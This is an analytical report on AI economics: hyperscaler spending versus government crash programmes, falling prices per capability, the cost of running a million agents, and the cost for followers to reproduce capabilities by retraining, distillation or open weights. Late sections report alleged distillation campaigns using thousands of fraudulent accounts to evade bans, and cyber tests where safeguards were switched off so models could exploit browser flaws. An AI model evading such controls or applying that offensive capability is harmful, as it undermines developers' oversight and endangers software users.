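The US government paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo and needed no profit from either. The hyperscalers pay with income from advertising, shopping, software and cloud services, and increasingly with outside capital. Because the hyperscalers need a return, investors now have some of the power over them that Congress had over NASA. Alphabet lost $500 billion of market value in a day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. Meta's non-voting shares would raise money without giving the buyers a say.

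In 2020, Levin and Maas described a programme on this scale as "effectively beyond the means of the private sector" and plausible only for a few of the richest states. Their paper, *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, examined when a government might launch a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every cognitive task. They expected this once researchers had solved the main theoretical problems and money could speed up the remaining engineering. Their benchmark was 0.4% of GDP, then about $80 billion a year.

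The prediction about money was wrong. 0.4% of current GDP is $132 billion, and each of the four hyperscalers plans to spend more than that in 2026. Amazon's cloud business alone would exceed it, at $143–161 billion. The prediction holds up better if it is limited to a single project with a single aim, which is what Levin and Maas had in mind. The hyperscalers' capex also serves ordinary customers, and OpenAI's $50 billion for compute is only 0.15% of GDP. But Levin and Maas also offered a looser definition, a programme 10 to 100 times larger than existing ones. OpenAI meets that definition, because no AI laboratory had even a few billion dollars a year in 2020.

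Levin and Maas took those small budgets as a sign that the field was not ready for a crash programme, reasoning that rich companies would invest far more if AGI were within reach. By that logic, today's spending suggests the companies think AGI is close, but it is not strong evidence of this because sales of existing AI could also justify much of the building. Levin and Maas compared AI with the bomb and the Moon landing, which had no private customers, and overlooked the possibility that an unfinished technology might earn enough to fund its own development.

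### What a national project could buy

In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if the government pooled the country's AI chips and spent the same share of GDP as it had on the Manhattan Project (0.4%, or $122 billion a year) or on NASA during Apollo (0.8%, or $244 billion). Such a run would use about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of Grok 3, the largest run they knew of.

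The calculation for the larger budget covers three years of purchases. It assumes that 80% of the money buys hardware, that each dollar initially buys 2.2 × 10^10 operations a second, and that this improves by 30% a year. The chips then run for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed, using low-precision arithmetic that doubles the rate:

Hardware: 0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10^10 = 1.7 × 10^22 operations a second

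Training run: 1.7 × 10^22 × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP

If spending is 0.4% of GDP, the result is half as large, at 6 × 10^28 FLOP. A second method, which projects Nvidia's sales to American buyers, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and about 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The headline figure lies between the results of the two methods. Holding that many chips would require 18 sites the size of Colossus 2.

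Berg and Ho estimated that the run would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City's average consumption of 5.7, and that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it. Their estimate of 7.4 gigawatts looks too low. It is hard to reproduce without assuming that chips running at 40% of peak speed also draw only 40% of their rated power, and chips in training draw much more than that. Without that assumption, the run would need up to about 18 gigawatts, twice the output of those gas plants.

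The assumption of spending $244 billion a year for three years seemed bold in 2025 but now looks modest. The total, $732 billion, is almost exactly what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 alone. If 65% of that money went on equipment and the companies pooled everything they bought, they could carry out a run of about 9 × 10^28 FLOP on Berg and Ho's other assumptions. But the companies are not pooling their equipment, since they compete with one another and have promised much of their capacity to customers. Berg and Ho estimated that consolidation by itself would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which would bring progress forward by about a year.

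More money would also buy less than the formula suggests. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out the effect of extra demand on chip prices, and that a war over Taiwan could cut off supply. They also note that developers must test their methods at intermediate sizes before a much larger run, which takes time whatever the budget. With chip supply already limiting construction in 2026, a government that added $244 billion a year would at first mostly bid against Amazon and Microsoft for the same chips.

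## The falling price of using a given capability

In March 2023 OpenAI charged $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4, which scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. In December 2024 Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% at a price of $0.12. These figures from Epoch AI amount to a 312-fold fall in 21 months, while hyperscalers greatly increased their spending on data centres. Estimates of how fast AI in general gets cheaper range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The estimates differ mainly because researchers hold different things fixed and count different models.

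### Measuring the price of a fixed capability

The usual method starts with a score on a benchmark, which is a standard test. The researcher finds the cheapest model that reaches the score at each date, then fits a straight line to the logarithms of the prices. The slope gives the annual decline. For GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond, the cheapest models were:

| Date | Model | Score | Price per million tokens |
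|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The first and last prices alone give one answer, and the line fitted through all six gives another:

First and last prices: ($37.50 ÷ $0.12)^(1/1.75) = about 27 times a year

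Fitted line: ($53.03 ÷ $0.08)^(1/1.75) = about 41 times a year

Epoch AI reports the second figure, rounded to 40. Almost all of the fall came in the first 14 months, and the price dropped by only a cent over the next seven. The method does not account for Phi 4 scoring far above the threshold. The threshold is also low, since guessing among the four possible answers to each question would score 25%.

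Epoch AI did the same for 21 score levels on six benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given level fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Its fitted prices imply a median of about 50. The highest rates come from very short periods. The fitted price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond fell 53-fold in seven months, a rate of roughly 900-fold a year. For all five levels first reached in 2024, the price fell by a factor of about 180 or more a year, but the data for each cover less than nine months. Epoch AI doubts that the fastest declines will last.

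### Why the estimates differ

A price per token is misleading if newer models need more tokens. Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, so a model with half the price per token and four times the tokens costs twice as much to use. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by multiplying the tokens each model used on a benchmark by their price at the time. They then fitted:

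log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a further point is harder to gain. The coefficient c measures how the cost changes over time at a constant score. The main sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, because a buyer would have no reason to choose the others.

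From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics problems in the style of the American AIME exam (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software bugs, the estimated fall was 4.7-fold a year, but this is based on 13 data points and its interval is 0.7 to 32, so the cost might have risen. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. The score levels that studies chose could therefore explain much of the disagreement between them.

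*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how the list price per token changed at constant capability across the whole market, rather than only among the cheapest models. It measures capability on a single scale that combines 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The decline came entirely from better models arriving at prices similar to those of the models they surpassed. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, and there was no decline in the first seven months of 2026.

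By Zhu's measure, the price of a completed task may not have fallen, since every interval for the change in price includes zero. But this evidence is weak, because Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model needs per task, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months.

The newest estimate, from Emberson and Roodman's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026), is much higher. They found that the lowest cost of completing tasks, across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so the data can't confirm or refute the estimate.

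| Estimate | What it tracks | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Cheapest token at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times, median about 50 |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest completed task | Since 2023 | 13 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Zhu | Token at a given capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

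Prices also fall more slowly in series that don't hold capability constant. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) finds that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or roughly threefold a year. Prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones.

The estimates of a 5- to 13-fold fall in price each year are the most useful for forecasting when a capability will become affordable, because they account for the number of tokens a task needs and track the cheapest option, which is what a new user with little money would look for. Zhu's index better describes the prices of the models on sale. It was flat in the first half of 2026, which is a reason not to assume that the earlier pace will continue.

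### Where the savings come from

Cheaper hardware explains less than half of the fall in price. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to separate the effects of hardware, algorithms and profit margins. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. If their prices fall more slowly than those of the market as a whole, the difference suggests that closed developers cut their margins. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they divide the open-model rate by the fall in hardware costs, which is about 30% a year.

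Their published rates give this breakdown. The factors multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm of the total:

| Annual fall due to | GPQA Diamond | AIME-style problems |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 times (21%) | 1.4 times (15%) |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 times (70%) | 3.3 times (48%) |
| Thinner margins | 1.2 times (9%) | 2.5 times (37%) |
| Total | 5.3 times | 11.7 times |

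Algorithms contribute a similar amount on both tests, but the estimated contribution of margins differs. That estimate is the difference between two uncertain rates, one for all models and one for open models. The intervals for the two rates overlap on both tests, so margins may not have changed at all.

"Algorithms" here covers everything technical apart from the hardware, including smaller models and better serving software. No published estimate separates the two, but examples show that both matter. In 2021, GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, scored 44% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, at $60 per million tokens. In September 2024, a version of Llama 3.2 with about 3 billion weights scored 64% at $0.08. If the cost of running a model is proportional to its size, the smaller size explains a factor of about 58 in the 750-fold fall in price. The investment firm a16z attributes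 the improvement in small models partly to training them on far more data than researchers once thought worthwhile.

One software improvement is speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than producing them one at a time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that this raises a server's total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Developers also store weights with fewer digits, so the weights move faster between memory and processor. A developer can adopt each of these methods only once, so continued price falls depend on finding new ones.

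### The rising cost of the best result

The cost of getting the best available result has risen. Gundlach and colleagues find that running whichever model held the record on their three benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the record costs ten times more. The extreme case was OpenAI's o3, which in December 2024 cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles. If prices fell at the rates Gundlach and colleagues found for fixed scores, the same result would cost $30 to $120 per task two years later.

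Part of the measured progress in AI comes from spending more on each answer. Among the models in the main sample, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when the cost of a run was held constant. The effect was much smaller on the other two tests. It also disappeared among the seven models that set GPQA Diamond records, although seven is too few to be conclusive.

Analysts disagree about whether the best results will keep getting more expensive. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, improves results largely by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps, but replies that this training has probably become much more efficient since o3.

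Recent results suggest that the steepest cost increases have ended, at least for now. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting cost $7.09 per task on a set of coding tests, about 15% more than a GPT-5-series model, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). On a separate set of office tasks, it needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for two of Anthropic's models. Fewer turns help offset a higher token price. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports scores of 97.5% and 90.4% on the first two versions of ARC-AGI, at only a slightly higher cost than earlier leaders.

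### Why spending grows while prices fall

Total spending on tokens is the number of tokens used multiplied by their average price, so cheaper tokens reduce spending only if use grows more slowly than the price falls. Investors worry about this possibility, and Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, presents falling token prices as a reason to doubt the boom.

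AI use, measured in tokens processed, grew about tenfold in a year both at Google and in an estimate for all providers together, according to Epoch AI. The capacity to serve a model of fixed size grew 3.4-fold a year. Epoch AI warns that the comparison is rough because it does not know the size of the models used, and smaller models need fewer chips for each token. Growth in capacity has since sped up for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts it at 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, when raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

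The average price has not fallen nearly as much as the price of a fixed capability, because customers move to better models. The mean list price of the models in Zhu's sample rose about 7% a year. GPT-4 cost an average of $37.50 per million tokens in 2023, using a common weighting of three tokens read for each one written. GPT-6 Astra costs $20 on the same basis. The price of a token from OpenAI's leading model has therefore fallen by less than half in three and a half years, while the price of matching GPT-4's science score fell by a factor of 300 within two years.

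Cheaper and more capable models also create uses that nobody would have paid for before. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. That is more than 20 million tokens per person per day, the length of well over a hundred novels, though most were read by the models rather than written. Some Apple engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as these employees, they would need 200 million to 4 billion written tokens a second. At the end of 2025, the world's Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest type, could produce 500 million to 20 billion a second from a large open model, depending on how much the model had to read for each request.

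Data-centre investment can therefore keep rising even though each unit of capability gets cheaper. If growth in demand for tokens slowed to match growth in capacity while models kept getting more efficient, the hyperscalers would have more chips than they needed.

### One copy and a million copies

One person using a capability faces very different costs from a company deploying it a million times. Epoch AI gives the example of Kimi K2.6, the most capable open-weight model on its index in May 2026. The model's trillion weights take up 500 gigabytes. A Blackwell chip has about 186 gigabytes of memory, so three chips can hold the weights and a fourth provides working memory. At an assumed $40,000 each, four chips would cost $160,000, not including the rest of the server.

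Renting is far cheaper for a single user. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At that price, one session running continuously at 35 tokens a second would produce about 3 million tokens a day, at a daily cost of around $36.

Sessions are cheap because they share hardware. Chips must read the model's weights from memory to generate each token, but one read can serve thousands of sessions at once. "A million copies" of a model therefore usually means a million simultaneous sessions, which need far fewer than a million sets of weights.

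The number of chips can be worked out from Epoch AI's totals. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 48,000 Blackwell racks with 72 chips each. If each request has the model read 8,000 tokens and write 1,000, they could together write 20 billion tokens a second:

Sessions per rack = 20 billion ÷ 48,000 ÷ 35 = about 12,000

Racks for a million sessions = 1,000,000 ÷ 12,000 = about 84

A rack draws roughly 0.15 megawatts including cooling. At $38 billion per gigawatt of data centre, its share of the capital is about $6 million. The same calculation for longer requests gives:

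| Tokens read per request | Sessions per rack | Racks for a million sessions | Chips | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 12,000 | 84 | 6,000 | $0.5 billion |
| 25,000 | 3,600 | 280 | 20,000 | $1.7 billion |
| 128,000 | 300 | 3,400 | 240,000 | $20 billion |

Long requests cost so much more because the chips must store a record of all the text processed so far in the session and read it again for each new token. Sessions can share the model's weights, but each needs its own record. Agents working on large software projects fall near the bottom of the table, and ordinary chatbot conversations fall near the top.

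The capital costs are approximate and probably low, because they assume that every rack is always full, with no spares. The leading closed models may also be larger than Kimi K2.6, though their developers do not publish the sizes.

A million agents handling long requests would therefore need capital on the scale of a national programme. Their 240,000 chips would have about 40% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known site. A single such agent needs a rented connection or a small server. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's inference chips could run about 7 million digital workers, still very few compared with the world's workforce. A year later Epoch AI expected the data centres under construction to support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

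Deploying a fixed capability at scale also gets cheaper over time. Among open models, the cost of achieving a given GPQA Diamond score fell four- to fivefold a year. If the cost of serving long requests fell at the same rate, the $20 billion cost of running a million agents as capable as today's would fall to about $1 billion in two years. A company could save money by waiting, but its competitors would by then be running better agents.

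## What it costs to reproduce a capability

A developer that wants a capability someone else already has can retrain a similar model, train a model on the original's outputs, download a model with public weights, or steal the weights. These routes differ in price, in how long the developer has to wait and in how much of the capability it gets.

### Retraining GPT-2

GPT-2 shows how far the cost of retraining can fall. OpenAI trained the model in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips, which took a week. At the rental price of the time, $8 per chip-hour, that comes to:

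32 chips × 168 hours × $8 = about $43,000

This calculation comes from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. In January 2026 Karpathy trained a slightly better model for $73. He compared the two on CORE, a score that combines 22 tests. By March a contributor to *nanochat*, Karpathy's open-source training program, had brought the cost down to $48. An earlier attempt, which Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes, provides a point in between:

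| Date | Hardware | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 32 TPU v3 | 168 hours | $43,000 |
| 2024 | 8 H100 | 24 hours | $672 |
| January 2026 | 8 H100 | 3.04 hours | $73 |
| March 2026 | 8 H100 | 2.02 hours | $48 |

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 fell about 600-fold from 2019 to January 2026, or by a factor of 2.5 a year. The starting price is uncertain, because Epoch AI's table of training costs lists GPT-2 at only about $4,000, roughly a tenth of the figure used here. Estimates based on rental prices are usually higher than Epoch AI's, but only by a factor of about two. Starting from $4,000, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 1.8 a year, although that compares an estimate of hardware wear in 2019 with a rental price in 2026.

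Cheaper hardware accounts for more than half of the saving up to 2024 on a logarithmic scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that computation became about ten times cheaper over those five years and that Karpathy's 2024 version, which used better data and did not train on the same text many times over, needed about a third as much computation. Together, the lower price and the smaller amount of computation explain a thirtyfold fall in cost. The remaining factor of a little over two probably comes from keeping the chips busier.

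The later runs used the same kind of server at almost the same hourly rate, so the saving since 2024 came mainly from shorter training times. Switching to a dataset from Nvidia alone cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The $48 does not include the cost of preparing that dataset.

GPT-2 is tiny by current standards. The *nanochat* run takes about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3's main training took about 80,000 times as much. Karpathy says talking to the *nanochat* model is like talking to a kindergartener.

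### How fast the required compute falls

For larger models, researchers estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given performance falls. They call this algorithmic progress, though it includes better data. In the three best-known estimates, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 3, 6 and 16–60 each year.

The lowest comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, where the test is how well a model predicts the next word. The compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months:

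2^(12 ÷ 8) = 2.8 times a year

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance is estimated to halve every 5 to 14 months (95% interval), equivalent to a fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason through problems, which has produced much of the recent improvement.

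Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores on practical tests instead. They placed models and benchmarks on one scale, so that they could compare models that had never taken the same test, and then related each model's score to its training compute:

Score = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the old score with e^(Δb ÷ k) times less compute. The researchers estimate that this saving is about sixfold a year, with a range of 1 to 50. The range is wide mainly because k is hard to measure, and they had to estimate it from 12 of Meta's Llama models. The saving would be 36-fold if the true k were half their estimate, and 2.4-fold if it were double.

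The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) directly measures how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's index of ten benchmarks, it finds the model that reached that score with the least training compute at each date, then fits a line. Between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year, and the weighted average was close to 60.

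Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, outperformed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 40 a year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it is a reasoning model and writes many more tokens.

### Which estimate suits a follower

The three estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A researcher forecasting how fast the best models will improve wants to isolate the contribution of new algorithms, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models from its main analysis. A follower can use everything the leaders have made available, including their published methods and their models' outputs, so the catch-up rate is the right one for estimating its costs.

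But the catch-up rate is also the least reliable. MIRI's fitted rates for individual scores range from a factor of 2 to about 30,000 a year, and some rest on only two models. The method also picks the model with the lowest estimated compute, so an underestimate can set the trend. Ho and colleagues tried much the same method in an appendix and found rates from a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median around 10. They considered it unreliable.

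Rohin Shah, one of their co-authors, made a similar objection in the discussion below *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, the full version of MIRI's analysis. He argued that two unusually inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had produced the high numbers. The author removed both and still got rates of 16 and 44 times a year. Shah withdrew that claim but still argued that developers increasingly train their models to do well on benchmarks, which makes catch-up look faster than it is. For the year to September 2026, he predicted a roughly 13-fold fall for one score, while MIRI's author predicted a 20-fold fall.

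Anson Ho, first author on the 3-times and 6-times papers, now guesses 10 times a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he accepts that his earlier method may have overstated growth rates by up to a factor of nine, because it assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. So people who disagree about methods now guess between 10 and 20. Their agreement is some reason to prefer those numbers to 3, but the guesses all draw on much the same small set of models.

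The rate may also depend on model size, which is a more serious problem for forecasts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared old and new methods by training small models. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, needed 6 times less compute than its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. At the scale of the largest models in 2023, this trend implies that the transformer accounts for 72% of all the gains, again measured in logarithms. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data.

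If that is right, small developers benefit less from algorithmic progress than large ones. The GPT-2 evidence is consistent with this. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that training at that scale became only 1.6 times more efficient each year with model and dataset size held fixed, or about 2.2 times with better use of data. The author also worked on the earlier study, so the two are not independent. The earlier study also extrapolates from experiments at up to 10^18 FLOP to models 100,000 times larger.

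Followers may also depend on leaders for algorithmic improvements. A survey and small experiments in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* found that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A follower can adopt such an advance cheaply once someone else has shown that it works.

### How long a follower has to wait

These rates give a waiting time. Suppose a capability costs C to train today, the cost falls by a factor of g each year, and a follower has a budget of B. After t years the cost is C ÷ g^t. Setting that equal to B and solving for t gives:

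t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(g)

Grok 4's training run cost about $500 million. With a budget of $5 million, roughly what a university consortium or a small country can manage, the follower has to wait for a hundredfold fall. The estimates above count only compute, and chips also become about 1.4 times cheaper each year for the same work, so the last column multiplies the two rates:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait | Wait with cheaper chips |
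|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.0 year |

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, so a $5 million version would become possible between the middle of 2026 and the autumn of 2029. If the cost fell sixfold a year, a follower with $50 million could build one only 1.3 years sooner.

DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check. Its final training run cost about a seventh as much as GPT-4's and came 21 months later, which means the cost fell by a factor of about three per year. V3 was also clearly the better model, so the cost of matching GPT-4 must have fallen faster.

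The formula leaves out several costs. Better algorithms do not make researchers' salaries fall, and a follower may also have to buy data. If a follower must spend a fixed sum S on staff and data, only B − S remains for compute:

t = ln(C ÷ (B − S)) ÷ ln(g)

If the follower spends $3 million of its $5 million budget on staff and data, its wait rises from 2.6 years to 3.1, assuming the compute cost of the capability falls sixfold a year. If staff and data cost more than the whole budget, the follower can never afford the capability, however cheap compute becomes.

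Failed runs and experiments add to C. In 2024, OpenAI spent about ten times as much on research compute as on final runs. A follower that had to repeat research in the same proportion would wait another 1.3 years at a sixfold annual rate. Most followers should need far less research because they already know roughly what to aim for.

The cost of a frontier training run has also grown about 2.4-fold a year, so a model released a year later costs about 2.4 times as much to reproduce at release. If that cost then falls sixfold a year, a follower with a fixed budget has to wait about half a year longer after release to afford the later model (ln(2.4) ÷ ln(6) ≈ 0.49). The follower therefore falls further behind the leaders even as it gains new capabilities. This growing lag matters a lot to a company trying to compete, but it offers little reassurance to a government worried about one dangerous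 capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, because it doesn't delay the date when that capability becomes affordable.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer sends the stronger model many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, but most companies that keep their weights private forbid outsiders from distilling their models.

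Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another, can save a lot of compute under good conditions. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the performance of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. But its developers had BERT's weights, and both models were small. A rival trying to copy a closed model usually has access only to the text it produces.

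American companies made detailed accusations against Chinese developers in 2026. *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that on 12 February OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI's letter described a shift from copying models' step-by-step reasoning to longer processes that generate artificial data, clean it and use it for further training.

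Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. The three companies allegedly bought access through resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic gave larger numbers in September, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports:

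| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | |
| Alibaba | | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | | over 400,000 in 20 days |

Distillation at these volumes would be cheap. A short exchange with GPT-6 Astra costs about seven cents. At that price, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost about $0.9 million and Alibaba's 151 million about $11 million. Long coding sessions could cost several times more, and resellers may charge more or less than the official price. Even at several times the cost, MiniMax would have spent only a few per cent of its $141 million yearly research compute budget.

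In July the US government also accused Moonshot of secretly distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3 and of using banned Nvidia chips (OECD, *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model*, 2026). In September three American security agencies named six Chinese companies. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

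China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese company SenseTime, said the accusations were an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Critics elsewhere point out that American developers are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. An intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough (*AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026).

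### How much capability distillation transfers

The accusations show how much data the companies may have taken, but not how much it improved their models. Anthropic has technical evidence about who sent the requests, and it says the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. But it has a commercial interest in that conclusion and supports export controls on chips. Just Security, a law and policy journal, concludes that Chinese efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, but it relies on the same disclosures.

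The volumes suggest that distillation supplements ordinary training rather than replacing it. If each exchange contained 1,000 written tokens, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 150 billion tokens, or 1% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used in V3's main training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would equal 0.001%. A small amount of good data can still matter a great deal in the later stages of training. For V3, those stages took only 5,000 of the 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers, and such grades can be used to reward a model during reinforcement learning.

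According to Caixin Global, the American accusation is that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to refine Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable 5, it must have trained most of K3 before it could collect any of that data.

An independent test of K3 suggests limits to what Moonshot obtained. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart asked models to exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs programs inside web browsers. The best closed models took full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 did so in none. But the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards. The public versions would often have refused such requests, so a company distilling them may have had little chance to copy this skill.

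Blocking distillation may provide better evidence of how much it matters. Anthropic reported in October that new safeguards had left distillers with 90–99% less data. If the Chinese models now fall behind, distillation probably mattered. But followers can also buy records of conversations from third parties, and *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this as much harder to stop than direct requests.

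A follower that distils a model, training its own on the original's outputs, still needs a good model to start from and chips to train it. It also needs access to the original, so it cannot distil a model that the developer keeps for internal use.

### Downloading open weights

A follower that downloads an open-weight model pays nothing for its original training, but needs chips to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as the earlier K2.6, so running it would take about ten Blackwell chips instead of four. The ten chips would cost about $400,000. The follower can also train the model further for a specific purpose, at a small fraction of the original training cost.

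The main limit is that the follower has to wait for someone to publish. Epoch AI has estimated that open models match the best closed models after about four months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber tasks.

Tests from 2026 broadly support the range for cyber tasks, though the result depends on the test. In March Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public models could complete just over half of a simulated attack on a company's network. In July K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps (53%) in another such simulation. If the two simulations are comparable, K3 was about four to six months behind. But by then the leading American models reached step 28.5 on average and completed the whole attack in six or seven attempts out of ten, compared with one in ten for K3. In the test with 41 software flaws,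 no open model had yet taken full control in any of them, so the lag on that test can't be expressed in months.

In September, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, rivalled Claude Mythos in hacking ability, according to Ruberry. Anthropic had a preview version of Mythos by the spring, so this lag would also be about half a year. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a political argument to make, but companies rarely gain customers by saying that a free model is as good as their own.

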